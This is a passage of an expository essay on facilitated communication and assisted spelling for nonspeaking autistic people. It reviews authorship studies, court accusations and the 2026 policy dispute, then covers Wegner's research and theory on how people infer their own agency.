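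### Turning students into facilitators

The facilitators at O.D. Heck had invested a lot of hope in their clients, which might explain why they deceived themselves. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998), Burgess, Kirsch, Shane and colleagues tested the method with 40 college students who had no such history. Irving Kirsch had previously explained hypnosis by expectation. The researchers used a commercial training video to teach the students to facilitate, then had each student help a woman they described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak. She was actually working for the researchers, and she did not know most of the information they had given the students.

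All 40 students produced answers that they credited at least partly to the woman, and most credited her with all of them. Eighty-nine per cent gave answers matching what they had learned beforehand. The students who did this most also tended to get stronger movements from a hand-held pendulum, which links the result to Chevreul's iron ring. Telling students about the controversy over facilitated communication made no difference.

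Some students may have credited the woman because they thought the researchers wanted them to, although the warning about the controversy had given them a good excuse not to. The experiment used an actor and cannot show what happened in any particular clinic, but it shows that after watching only a short video, a facilitator can type her own knowledge and believe it is somebody else's. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), thought the effect was too common to result from dissociation, which researchers usually find in only a small part of the population.

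Gertrude Stein's volunteers had also responded readily, but they mostly produced loops. These students answered questions, which suggests that people lose the sense of authorship more easily when they can attribute what they produce to someone else who is present.

### How a push chooses a letter

The picture tests show whose knowledge determined the words, but not how that knowledge affected the typing. Emiko Kezuka (1997) examined the forces between a girl she called J and J's mother. *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*, a post on the same critics' website, describes the study in detail. The mother had developed a technique similar to facilitated communication and had used it for more than six years. She touched J's hand, shoulder, head or sleeve, and with this help J seemed to write letters, poems, essays and a foreign language. J could press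 the keys of a word processor without being touched, but she never produced a message that way.

The family treated the tests as a telepathy game in which J typed the number and suit of a playing card. She answered correctly when her mother could see the card. Kezuka then replaced the mother's touch with a plastic rod or a ribbon attached to J's little finger, and measured the force passing along it. She also recorded muscle activity in J's forearm and in the mother's arm and shoulder.

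The mother's force held J's finger back when it started to leave the right key, and pulled it back when it overshot. Slowed-down video showed J making several quick movements above the keyboard before pressing a key, as if waiting for a slight change in pressure. J also moved her body to feel the full weight of her mother's hand. Kezuka concluded that J was receiving physical force and not words.

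J's own muscles moved her finger and pressed the keys, but her mother selected the letters by resisting every movement except the right one. A facilitator can do this without pushing the finger to a key, by letting it wander and tensing slightly at the right moment, and may well feel that she has only been following. Kezuka thought that the mother's part was a kind of ideomotor response and that J had learned to respond to it through years of encouragement.

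Kezuka also tried the game with pairs of nondisabled people and found the same effect. Some reported that their hands "felt heavy" after they had moved past the correct answer. This makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to J and her mother, though they were the only mother and child studied, and they did not use Crossley's exact method. Kezuka thought a practised pair might not need to touch at all, since the facilitator could also signal with small movements or sounds.

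Crossley disliked the idea that people were passing messages by telepathy, and although she resisted controlled testing, she thought such cases needed closer examination. A typist who knows what only the facilitator has seen is either telepathic or receiving cues, and Kezuka had measured such cues.

### What facilitators notice

Hundreds of facilitators have reported that the words came from the other person, and Wegner and colleagues thought it unlikely that so many were lying. Janyce Boynton, a former facilitator, wrote about her experience in an article subtitled "Confessions of a Former Facilitator". Shane cites her in arguing that a well-meaning facilitator can be completely unaware of writing the messages. The staff at O.D. Heck appear to have been similarly unaware, and the test results devastated them.

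The facilitators' belief had a physical basis, because the arm under a facilitator's hand really does move. A facilitator only has to misjudge how much of the movement is hers, while a medium writing alone has to attribute all of her hand's movement to something invisible. McGill University also describes a motive, the wish to be the person who rescues someone from silence.

It is harder to see how a facilitator could compose a whole essay without noticing. On the same critics' website, *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* argues that ideomotor action has very little to do with long, sophisticated messages. A facilitator might compose one a little at a time, with each word she takes for the other person's leading her to expect the next, much as sitters at a table who have spelled most of a word will push for its last letter. This is a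 guess about how small cues could add up, and nobody has tested it on long texts. The picture tests do not depend on it, because they concern the source of the content and not the facilitator's experience.

### Accusations

In 1992 a 16-year-old autistic girl named Betsy Wheaton appeared to accuse her father and brother of sexual abuse through a facilitator. Lawyers in the case asked Shane to find out who was writing. He showed pictures to Wheaton and the facilitator separately, sometimes the same picture and sometimes different ones. Every correct answer named something the facilitator had seen, according to *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

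Shane wrote that over three decades he tested many more pairs for the courts and that the facilitator was always the author. Borrell reports that facilitated messages accused parents and caregivers of sexual abuse in more than a dozen cases. Authorities took children from their homes and sometimes jailed parents, often without physical evidence or any other testimony. Crossley was the facilitator in at least one case where the allegation turned out to be false.

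A facilitator who suspects abuse may type her suspicion, just as the facilitators at O.D. Heck typed the names of their own pictures. She will then read it as a disclosure and report it. A message-passing test can show that the typed accusation is not the disabled person's testimony, but it cannot show that the abuse did not happen, so investigators must then look for other evidence. Ignoring the accusation altogether would also be dangerous, since people who cannot speak are vulnerable to abuse and have difficulty reporting it.

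Facilitated words can also be taken as consent. The Netflix documentary *Tell Them You Love Me* covers a case of sexual exploitation involving facilitated communication. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, defends people who spell with an assistant. His lab's page, *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs*, acknowledges worries, based on "some tragic examples", that an assistant could harm someone and then claim that the person had consented. He does not think this is a good reason to stop people from learning to communicate with assistance.

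### Holding the board and not the hand

Newer methods avoid the most obvious problem by not supporting the hand. Soma Mukhopadhyay, a former chemistry teacher from India, developed the Rapid Prompting Method in the 1990s for her autistic son Tito and brought it to the United States in 2001. She holds up an alphabet board, tells the student something, and asks a question about it, which the student answers by pointing to letters. She charges $110 for a 45-minute session. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained with her, founded a very similar method called Spelling to Communicate, which now has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

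The reasoning is still that a movement problem keeps the person from expressing the language they have. *Rhythm and music for promoting sensorimotor organization in autism* explains that pointing with one finger from the shoulder demands less fine control than speaking, signing or typing with ten fingers. Practitioners may also speak rhythmically between letters to keep the person pointing.

An assistant who doesn't touch the speller can still influence which letters the speller chooses. Brendan Borrell watched Mukhopadhyay shift the board to bring an "O" closer to a teenager's finger. In another session he saw a 12-year-old hold the board himself and sound out several vowels. In 2026 the New York Times reporter saw Mukhopadhyay lean toward a letter and tap her thigh under the board. Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller accept that an assistant can steer the answers. Mukhopadhyay said she often sees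 parents do it out of enthusiasm but does not think it is her place to interfere.

Researchers have run hardly any controlled tests of these methods, partly because the leading practitioners refuse to take part. They say the tests pressure disabled people to prove themselves to sceptics. In the early 2000s Richard Kubina of Pennsylvania State University tried to organise a small trial, and he says Mukhopadhyay told parents and teachers not to cooperate. She says she does not remember him but does caution parents about some research.

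Kevin Ayres of the University of Georgia recruited for two years and found one family to take part in his study. He tested the mother and her teenage son, both when she knew the answers and when she did not, and found no evidence that the son was communicating. The mother withdrew consent before the paper appeared in a journal, saying that the researchers had compromised her identity, though she had told others that she was taking part. The university's ethics board cited minor lapses and recommended destroying the data, but it did not find that the researchers had lied to her.

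A Pennsylvania school held a validation trial of Spelling to Communicate after a pupil's parents asked for the method to be used in class. According to the official who decided the dispute, the pupil answered correctly only when the teacher had given the assistant the answer key. In another study, nine children worked with Mukhopadhyay and her colleagues, and all nine gave more correct answers when they were not looking directly at the board. This suggests that the adults were responsible for the correct answers.

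These findings count against the newer methods, but they are much weaker than the evidence against facilitated communication. Each of the two controlled tests involved only one pair, and neither has been published in a journal. The study of nine children did not separate what the assistant knew from what the child knew. Most of the case against the newer methods rests on their resemblance to facilitated communication, which failed.

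### The case for the spellers

Supporters of facilitated communication and of the newer methods both argue that someone who can spell might still fail a message-passing test. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, point out that children who speak get years of practice in telling adults things the adults don't know, while children who can't speak get very little. Lessons with a letterboard also usually concern things the assistant already knows. An unfamiliar room, the presence of a researcher and high anxiety could make the test harder still. Jaswal Lab compares this with William Labov's research on African American children, whom scientists had wrongly judged linguistically deprived because their tests were poor.

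Heyworth and colleagues argue that researchers who expect nonspeaking people to be incompetent design tests to confirm it, then dismiss evidence to the contrary. They count over a hundred peer-reviewed articles in favour of facilitated communication and about 40 quantitative studies against it. They also say that studies which made allowances for anxiety and sensory difficulties were more likely to confirm that the disabled person was the author.

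The objections are good reasons not to conclude much from a single failure, and to test people in a familiar place with an assistant they know. They do not explain why the typist so often names the picture shown to the assistant. Jaswal Lab accepts that such answers show that an assistant can influence the typist. Counting the articles for and against is not much help, because many of those in favour analyse transcripts or videos of ordinary sessions in which the facilitator knows the topic. Such articles cannot separate what the facilitator knows from what the typist knows. Reviewers who admitted only controlled experiments found overwhelming evidence that the facilitator was in control.

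Some of the favourable evidence shows that the disabled person contributes something. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text written with physical facilitation* (2023) identified two styles in the texts it analysed, the facilitator's and the disabled person's. The researchers called the result co-creation, but they could not tell which person had contributed a given sentence. One person can also write in more than one style, as Cummins did when she wrote archaic English for Cleophas, and a facilitator might adopt a different style for each client without realising it.

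The accelerometer case report found that the typist's finger began to move towards letters before the facilitator's did, which is evidence that the typist's hand was not wholly passive. This finding does not show who chose the letters, because J also moved first and her mother influenced where she stopped.

Jaswal's eye-tracking study is the best-known evidence for the newer methods. Its nine participants were autistic teenagers and young adults who had used a letterboard for at least two and a quarter years. They wore glasses that recorded their gaze while a familiar assistant read them an article, asked them 24 questions and held the board without touching them. Some questions had a single answer, and others were open-ended, such as one about something they had had to wait for.

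On average, 94 per cent of the letters the participants pointed to were correct for the word they were spelling. The median gap between letters within correctly spelled words was 952 milliseconds. Participants looked at 71 per cent of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second before. Like fluent typists, they were slower at the start of a new word than inside one, and faster with letter pairs that are common in English, such as "nt", than with rare ones such as "tn". Jaswal and colleagues argued that the participants must have selected the letters themselves, because an assistant could not have signalled one of 26 letters each second so reliably.

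The study makes it unlikely that the assistant was moving the board under a passive finger, at least for the participants who looked ahead most. Rates of looking ahead ranged from 32 to 99 per cent, so the argument is much weaker for some of the nine. The estimate that signalling would be too slow also assumes that each letter needs its own signal, but someone who knows how to spell "sunflower" needs a hint only for the first few letters. The pauses would then come at the beginnings of words, where Jaswal's group found them. The signal could also be as simple as the assistant leaning towards a letter, which the speller's eyes can follow in a fraction of a second.

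Sceptics who make this reply to Jaswal have to assume that the participants could spell, which some sceptics doubt. His evidence is therefore stronger on whether the participants could spell than on whether they wrote the answers themselves. The assistant had read the article and asked the questions, so she knew what a sensible answer would be. The researchers could have kept the same room, lesson and assistant but had someone else ask the questions while the assistant wore headphones. The participants would still have been answering someone who knew the lesson, as usual, so their lack of practice in reporting new information would have mattered much less.

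A later study from Jaswal's group, *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, removed the assistant's board. Instead, 31 nonspeaking autistic people tapped letters as they pulsed on a screen. Before some trials, the experimenter told them that the letters would spell a particular sentence, such as "I should water the backyard today". If they knew the spelling, they could predict the next letter and tap it sooner than in a meaningless sequence. The group as a whole was faster on the sentences, as were 16 of the 31 participants individually. The other 15 may have been unable to spell, or may have got tired or distracted during more than 550 targets.

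This is good evidence that some people who cannot speak know more about spelling than others have assumed. But the experimenter supplied the sentence, so the participants did not have to compose one. Gurney had likewise told a hypnotised man what to write about the snow. Jaswal says the study was not meant to authenticate any method of communication. Katharine Beals criticised its design and conclusions in "Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people", which is listed in *Critiques of Facilitated Communication*.

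The most persuasive evidence is that some nonspeaking people type alone. Jaswal names Jordyn Zimmerman and Hari Srinivasan, who he says learned in different ways. When he was 11, Tito Mukhopadhyay published a book that included his poetry. He also wrote by himself on a notepad in front of a reporter. If nobody else is holding the board, there is little doubt about who chose the letters. But typing alone does not settle who wrote what the same person spelled earlier with help, or what other people spell with help now.

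Soma Mukhopadhyay told the New York Times that about 15 of her thousands of students had gone on to write or type on their own. That is fewer than one in a hundred, even if she had taught only two thousand. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the letterboard helped those 15 or they would have learned anyway. Tito may not be typical, since by age 12 he also had a large, though garbled, spoken vocabulary.

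### A review with no studies in it

In July 2026, Schlosser, Shane and colleagues published a systematic review of authorship in the Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate and variants of those methods. They found no study that could establish who writes the messages. They would accept only experiments that controlled what the assistant and the speller each knew. Of more than 5,800 records, they read 25 in full and rejected all of them. They recommended that people stop using the methods, or not adopt them, until independent studies show that the speller is the author.

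Emily Willingham, writing in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, objected that the researchers had chosen criteria that guaranteed an empty result and had predicted in their published plan that they would find few studies or none. She also noted that Shane develops communication devices and testifies in court. Jaswal, whose child spells with a letterboard, complained that the review excluded standard methods such as eye-tracking. He compared the review to searching ten years of research for studies of whether six-month-olds reach for hidden objects, finding none, and concluding that babies don't know hidden objects still exist.

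The rule was narrow, but for a good reason. Eye-tracking can show that someone looked at a letter before touching it, but it can't show where the word came from if the assistant also knew the answer. Jaswal is right, however, that a review that finds no eligible studies is not a negative result, since it can't show whether a given person is the author of her messages.

Schlosser recommends against the methods anyway because, as he argues in *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free*, strong evidence against a closely related method should make people cautious about the new ones. That seems right as a policy for schools and courts, because wrongly attributed messages can do serious harm. It is weaker as a prediction about individuals, especially those who are close to typing alone.

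Willingham also asked why the critics had not run the experiment themselves, but Kubina and Ayres had tried. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) called for research on which learners the methods help, but wrote that "More message passing studies are not what we have in mind" (quoted in The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*). They correctly pointed out that failing a message-passing test does not show that a person will never learn to type independently. That would justify studying letterboards as a way of teaching people to type, but not treating what a learner spells with help as her own words in the meantime.

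David Amaral, the journal editor who had invited their commentary, left a conference with the impression that assistants were doing little or no manipulating, though he said he was no expert. He still thinks message-passing is "a very reasonable strategy", provided researchers test enough people to see whether it works for some and not for others. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, is now running blinded tests of assisted spelling and recording the brain activity of nonspeaking people to look for signs that they understand speech.

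### The committee and the bestseller

The dispute reached the US government before these tests had produced results. In January 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, appointed several supporters of assisted spelling, including two nonspeaking people, to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which advises on federal autism research and policy. One of the two, Elizabeth Bonker, has asked Kennedy's department to support training for those who want it. PhillyVoice (2026) reports that at the committee's first public session, on 28 April, three other members said their nonspeaking adult children were learning to spell. The committee then passed a resolution, with wording from Bonker, that called "robust" communication programmes essential for autistic people.

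A group of mainstream autism researchers and advocates had set up a rival body, the Independent Autism Coordinating Committee, in March. At its meeting Amy Lutz, a historian of medicine whose adult son is autistic, said she did not want a penny to go to "debunked interventions like spelling". She argued that time spent on it takes people away from better-supported teaching. Jaswal answers this worry by saying that his nine participants had received an average of about 14 years of speech therapy before they started using a letterboard.

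"Debunked" is accurate for facilitated communication, in which someone supports the hand, but "unproven" would be fairer for the methods that Bonker wants the government to pay for. The reporters who met Bonker asked why, after 23 years as a speller, she couldn't communicate without her mother holding the keyboard. She typed that she could in some settings, but not in interviews with strangers. She considers demands for testing disrespectful to disabled people.

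The press took up the question of authorship after Woody Brown, an autistic man whose mother holds his letterboard, published the novel *Upward Bound* in March. It became a New York Times bestseller after the two appeared on the *Today* show on 1 April. His mother spoke in full sentences that she said were his, but as far as viewers could see, they did not match the letters he pointed to. The mismatch is a reason to doubt what she read out on the show, but it doesn't establish who wrote the book. Matching letters wouldn't have established that either, unless his mother did not know what he was going to say.

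## Wegner's theory of how people judge what they caused, 1999 to 2026

People can usually tell their own movements from someone else's without trying, but facilitators make mistakes about this. Daniel Wegner, who developed the best-known version of retrospective inference, thought that mediums and facilitators infer what they have caused by the same process as everyone else, but in circumstances that lead to the wrong answer.

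Wegner and Wheatley set out the theory in 1999 in *Apparent Mental Causation*. They started from the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody perceives one billiard ball making another move. We see that one movement regularly follows the other, and we infer that the first caused the second. Wegner and Wheatley asked readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You look away, look back and think that it will move again, and it does. You would soon feel that you were moving the branch. They thought people come to feel that they move their own limbs in much the same way.

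### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

Wegner and Wheatley proposed three conditions for feeling that your thought caused an act. The thought has to come shortly before the act (priority), it has to fit the act (consistency), and no other cause can be apparent (exclusivity). Suppose you think of a tree branch moving. You would not feel that you had moved it if it moved before you had the thought, if something else moved instead, or if you saw someone shaking the trunk.

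Wegner and Wheatley could only guess how soon before an act a thought must come for the act to feel willed. People looking at a drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways tend to switch between them about every three seconds, and a thought may last no longer than that. Without rehearsal, people can hold something in mind for about thirty seconds at most. On either estimate, planning an act long in advance should do little to make it feel willed. As an example, they imagined a woman who thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets the idea, and does it days later at a quiet dinner party.

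All three conditions can fail for a Ouija sitter. Suppose she asks a spirit for its name and the pointer slides to M. Priority fails if she had no letter in mind beforehand, or thought of M only when the pointer was nearly there. Consistency fails if she was thinking of somebody called Kate. Exclusivity fails because other people's fingers are on the pointer and she expects a spirit to move it.

After M, A and R, however, she may well be expecting a Y. Her thought now comes before the movement and fits it, but sitters don't usually report that they began spelling the word themselves at the last letter. If the theory is right, the presence of other possible causes must be enough by itself to remove the feeling of causing the movement. A later section covers the gaze study of Ouija users, which addresses how often sitters anticipate a letter.

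Wegner and Wheatley used consistency to explain why dowsing rods and pendulums seem to move by themselves. A dowser holds a forked stick under tension, so a small movement of the wrists can make its point jump up or down. Moving the hand one way sends a pendulum's weight the other way, and a badly timed attempt to stop the swing can increase it. People therefore lose track of how their intentions relate to the result. But Wegner and Wheatley noted that a pendulum usually moves as its holder expects. The thought "it will swing in a circle" comes just before the circle and fits it exactly, while thoughts about the hand do not match. The theory needs a rule for which description of the act the thought has to fit, and they didn't give one.

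Ordinary writing doesn't fit the priority condition well, because few people have each word of a letter in mind before they write it, yet they still feel that they wrote the letter. Wegner and Wheatley allowed for exceptions, since people sometimes claim to have intended things they could only have known about afterwards. A letter-writer's rough idea of what she wants to say may be enough to make her feel that she wrote the words, provided nothing else looks like a cause. On this reading, she differs from Cummins mainly in that Cummins could credit the words to Cleophas.

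This explanation fits mediums, who can credit a spirit, but not Solomons and Stein, who had no spirit to credit and whose words didn't feel like their own even when they anticipated them. Wegner and Wheatley said that internal causes, such as habits, can compete with a thought, and this might apply to the two students, who had trained their hands for a long time. But if a habit can always count as a rival cause, the theory can accommodate any report from any writer. A fair test has to set the conditions before anyone reports a feeling.

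### The I Spy experiment

If people infer their own will from cues, the right cues should make someone who has done nothing feel that she has acted. Wegner and Wheatley tested this with a setup modelled on the Ouija board. Each of 51 University of Virginia students sat across a small table from an experimenter's assistant posing as another student. Both rested their fingertips on a 12-centimetre square board on top of a computer mouse. Together they moved it in slow circles, which moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty small toys from the children's book *I Spy*.

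About every thirty seconds, the student and her partner had to stop, and each privately marked a line to show how far they had intended the stop. The line ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. The student's headphones played music as a signal to stop, along with single words that she took for a mild distraction. She believed her partner was hearing different words.

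The partner was actually hearing instructions. On four trials he had to bring the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, at a particular moment. The student heard the word "swan" thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. On the other trials the partner let her stop wherever she liked.

Students rated the forced stops 52 on average, barely below the 56 they gave to stops they had been free to make. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after, as the priority condition predicts.

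The students might have been steering towards the toys themselves, so Wegner and Wheatley checked the free stops. The cursor stopped an average of 7.6 centimetres from a toy the student had just heard named, and 7.8 centimetres from a toy when the word had named something that wasn't in the picture. The difference was not significant. Hearing a word apparently did not draw the cursor towards the toy, so the students probably weren't helping with the forced stops.

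The data were limited, though, because the partner could not always force the stop. Each timing had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four timings. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

It is also unclear what a rating of 52 means. It is close to the middle of the line, where a student who was unsure would put her mark, and the average for the free stops was not far from the middle either. The line gave her no way to indicate that her partner had made the stop. She had also been moving the board with him throughout, so she could reasonably think she had contributed to a joint action and overestimate her share. Some students told the experimenters that they had been searching the picture for the toys they heard named. A student who has just found the swan and wants the cursor to go there isn't wholly mistaken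 if she says she intended the stop, though she may be wrong about whether her intention had any effect.

Later experiments removed some of these difficulties. In one, Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner replaced the partner with a computer. People tried to stop a square moving on a screen, knowing that the computer might have stopped it instead, and they claimed more credit if the experimenters had briefly shown them the stopping position first. In 2004 Wegner's group had people look in a mirror while someone behind them reached forward with gloved hands, where their own hands would have been. People who heard each instruction before the hands carried it out reported more control over the hands. Since they weren't moving, they could not have been overestimating their share of a joint movement. The effect was modest, and no one seems to have believed outright that the hands were theirs. These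 experiments show that a well-timed thought can strengthen people's sense of having done something, but not that it can fully convince them.

### Clever Hands

Facilitators have too little sense of agency, whereas people in the I Spy experiment had too much. To study the facilitators' mistake, Wegner and colleagues designed a set of experiments named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions in 1904 by tapping its hoof. Its trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, leaned forward slightly when someone asked a question and straightened up when Hans had tapped enough times. He did not know he was doing this, and he angrily denied it even after an investigator explained it.

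They first tested, without a partner, whether people can keep what they know from affecting what they do. They asked 64 Harvard students to answer 28 yes-or-no questions as randomly as possible. Twenty were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and eight were hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. Random answers should be right about half the time. The students got 54 per cent of the hard questions right but 82 per cent of the easy ones. People waiting for trains at Boston's South Station got 90 per cent of the easy ones right.

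Offering $50 for the most random answers made no difference in a second experiment, and neither did a two-second time limit. Wegner and colleagues suggested that the correct answers were "uncontrolled", though they admitted that failing to find an influence doesn't prove that none exists. Their own results give some reason to doubt the suggestion. A class of 16 students who had discussed randomness for five minutes and heard advice such as flipping a coin in their heads got only 64 per cent of the easy questions right. In the timed experiment, answers that took less than a second were close to chance, perhaps because people pressed a key before the correct answer came to mind.

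The next experiments added a partner. The experimenter told each student about facilitated communication and said the study would test a version of it on people without disabilities. The student put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and the partner rested two fingers on top of the student's. The partner was supposed to think of each answer without pressing anything, and the student was supposed to sense which key the partner wanted. In fact, the partner was working for the experimenters and heard only the question numbers and a prompt to answer, so any knowledge in the answers had to come from the student.

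The 19 students in the first of these experiments answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly. They credited the partner with 36 per cent of the influence on the answers, though the partner had none. All of them gave the partner some credit, and six gave the partner more than they gave themselves. The table also covers the two later experiments.

| What the student did | Easy questions answered correctly | Influence credited to the partner |
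|---|---|---|
| Sensed the partner's fingers (19 students) | 87% | 36% |
| Did so after a film supporting facilitated communication | 82%, both film groups together | 41% |
| Did so after a film debunking it | 82%, both film groups together | 24% |
| Sensed the partner's fingers (31 students) | 92% | 43% |
| Sat near the partner without touching, and tried to empathise (39 students) | 94% | 32% |

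The films, cut from the same television documentary, changed how much credit the partner got but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Students who had seen the supportive film were also more inclined to say they had felt a pulse from the partner's finger just before responding, although the partner was sending no signals. Even students who had seen the method debunked gave the partner almost a quarter of the credit. In the same experiment, the experimenters told some students that the partner was hearing the questions too faintly to notice them. This affected neither accuracy nor credit, so the students weren't answering correctly just to avoid making the partner look stupid. Removing the touch didn't affect accuracy and seemed to reduce the credit, but that reduction fell just short of significance.

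Students who answered more easy questions correctly gave the partner neither more nor less credit. Wegner and colleagues concluded that producing an action and attributing it to somebody are separate processes. On their account, the students' hands moved in the ordinary way, and the error came afterwards, when the students worked out who was responsible. This differs from Carpenter's explanation, in which a medium's hand moves by a special route that bypasses the will. It also avoids the objection that ideomotor action can't account for long messages, since automatic writers would produce them by the same processes as everyone else.

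The films also provide a fairly direct test between the two explanations of agency. Two groups made the same finger movements but were told different things about whether their partner could be communicating, and their reports differed, as retrospective inference predicts. A defender of the comparator account can answer that the students gave one overall rating after fifty questions. A film might easily change a considered judgement like that, and the rating may not reflect how each key press felt at the time.

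The question was also a little ambiguous, because it asked who was influencing the answers. A student who pressed "yes" because she imagined that her partner would say yes could fairly give him some of the credit, especially if she had been told to empathise. On average, the students kept more than half the credit for themselves, while most of the students in Burgess's typing experiment credited the supposedly disabled woman with everything. Clever Hands weakens the feeling of authorship without removing it, perhaps because pressing a key for "yes" leaves less room for confusion than typing words under someone else's wandering hand.

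### Clever Hands under hypnosis

Polito, Barnier and Connors (2018), in *Hypnotic Clever Hands*, tested whether suggestion could change people's answers as well as their feeling of authorship. They gave the version of the task without a partner to 60 highly hypnotisable people, who behaved like Wegner's students in the first quiz. In the second quiz, the researchers used three hypnotic suggestions. One told people to respond randomly. The other two were modelled on symptoms of psychosis. For thought insertion, they suggested that someone else was dictating the answers, and for alien control, that someone else was controlling the responses.

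The suggestion to respond randomly had little effect. The suggestion of thought insertion made people answer more questions correctly, though they still believed they were responding randomly. The suggestion of alien control also involved an outside agent, but it made people answer fewer questions correctly, bringing their answers closer to chance. Polito (2018), in *Hypnosis and automatic behaviours*, adds that the thought-insertion group was slightly better at estimating how many answers it had got right.

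Polito's suggestions changed what people did, which is a problem for the view that hypnosis changes only how people monitor their actions. By contrast, Terhune and Hedman (2017) reported that highly suggestible people's sense of agency is less sensitive to a hidden lag in a cursor they are moving, which fits cold control and similar theories. The two findings are compatible if suggestion can affect both monitoring and control. But they count against using Clever Hands as evidence that a story about who is responsible doesn't change the action itself, even though Wegner's films didn't change it.

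Polito interpreted the alien-control result as evidence that hypnosis can inhibit something people can't normally control. Kaufman (2018), in *Hypnosis breakthrough in changing ingrained behaviour*, quotes him as saying that people who take the quiz all believe they are right about half the time, when the true figure is closer to 80 per cent. Wegner's students were more accurate. In the first experiment they estimated that they had got 70 per cent of all the questions right, and the actual figure was 74 per cent. Those who had done better also tended to give higher estimates. The students knew that their knowledge was influencing their answers, even if they underestimated how much.

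It's also unclear whether they were unable to answer randomly, since five minutes of discussion helped one class do so and the fastest answers were close to chance. Under alien control, people may have stopped attending to the questions, which would also produce random answers. Cold control theory holds that people can do deliberately whatever they do under suggestion. It could survive this result if someone showed that motivated people can learn, with practice, to answer as randomly as people under the suggestion. The experiment would need to compare the suggestion with the best deliberate strategy, and it would help to include people who don't respond to hypnosis.

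### From mistakes to an illusion

Wegner concluded more broadly from all this that the feeling of causing an act can't be a direct perception of the mind causing it, because the feeling can be absent when people act and present when they don't. Ouija players do something without feeling that they did it, and people in I Spy feel partly responsible for something someone else did. Wegner and Wheatley also cited a woman with alien hand syndrome, a disorder that follows brain damage. Her left hand groped for nearby objects, pulled at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she tied the arm down at night. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it had a will of its own.

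They also cited the physiologist Benjamin Libet's experiments from the 1980s, which used the clock task that researchers later gave to meditators and highly hypnotisable people. Libet recorded people's brain activity while they chose when to move a finger. The activity began at least 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people became aware of their intention to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Wegner and Wheatley proposed that separate unconscious processes produce the thought of an act and the act itself. In their account, the thought seems to cause the act because it comes first and matches it, much as a falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it.

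Wegner and Wheatley (1999) were inconsistent about how far the feeling of will misleads people. They wrote that the real and apparent causes of an action probably coincide some of the time, and that the feeling can indicate that the mind is causing the action, though it is "not conclusive". A few paragraphs later they called the belief that conscious thoughts cause actions an error. Wegner titled his 2002 book *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, but in *The mind's best trick* he said only that experiences of will often depart from the actual causes and so "might not reflect" direct perception of them. In *Précis of The illusion of conscious will* (2004), he treated the feeling as a sign that we think we have caused an action.

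The experiments and the history of table-turning give reasonably good support to the modest claim in these statements, that people infer their own agency and sometimes get it wrong. Much more evidence is needed for the stronger claim that conscious thoughts do not cause actions.

### Do intentions do anything?

The philosophers Eddy Nahmias, Tim Bayne and Alfred Mele have objected to the step from the modest claim to the strong one. As Nahmias (2005) explains, Wegner moved from experiments such as I Spy to the conclusion that an unconscious inference produces our experience of mental causation. Even if that is right, the inference could usually be correct. A smoke alarm sometimes goes off without a fire and sometimes fails to go off during one, but these errors don't show that fires never happen. Bayne similarly points out that the brain also has to interpret signals from the eyes, which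 doesn't make everything we see an illusion.

Libet's finding that unconscious brain activity precedes the conscious intention to move doesn't rule out the intention as a cause. The activity could lead to the intention, which could then help to bring about the movement. Wegner and Wheatley also cited an experiment in which magnetic pulses over the brain's motor area influenced which index finger people moved, although the people felt that they were choosing freely. The participants had evidently missed one influence on their choice, but that doesn't show that their choosing had no influence on the movement.

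The phrase "conscious will" adds to the confusion because Wegner, following Hume, used it for the feeling of doing something. Most people think that their intention moves their arm, not this feeling. An intention might still cause the movement even if the feeling comes from a later inference. A person could then be wrong about whether she willed a particular act even though her plans shaped most of what she did.

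Mele has offered evidence that conscious decisions affect what people do. In experiments on implementation intentions, one group decides exactly when and where to do something, such as exercise, while another only intends to do it. The people with a specific plan are considerably more likely to follow through. Since the groups differ in what they consciously decided, the decision appears to affect whether they act.

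Wegner's side has a good reply to the comparison with the smoke alarm. We can check an alarm by looking for a fire, but we can't observe our own intentions causing movements. Most people believe that their conscious thoughts move them because that is how it feels. If an inference produces this feeling whenever a fitting thought comes at the right time, the feeling would be there whether or not the thought did anything, so it can't be the main evidence that intentions cause acts. In *Self is Magic*, Wegner suggested that the mind gives us only a poor account of its own operations and that the impression of free will comes from trying to make sense of it.

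Implementation intentions, which are plans to act on a particular cue, might be a reason to think that conscious thought affects what people do. Wegner and Wheatley had themselves cited the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's research on these plans for the suggestion that people who make them may later act automatically, without feeling that they willed the action. Wegner could answer that the experimenter's instruction changed something in the brain, and that the conscious thought was only a sign of that change. But he would then be conceding that forming the plan changed what people did, and disputing only whether being conscious of the plan mattered. Settling that would require comparing people who had formed the same plan with and without being aware of it, and it is hard to see how to give people a detailed exercise plan that they don't know about.

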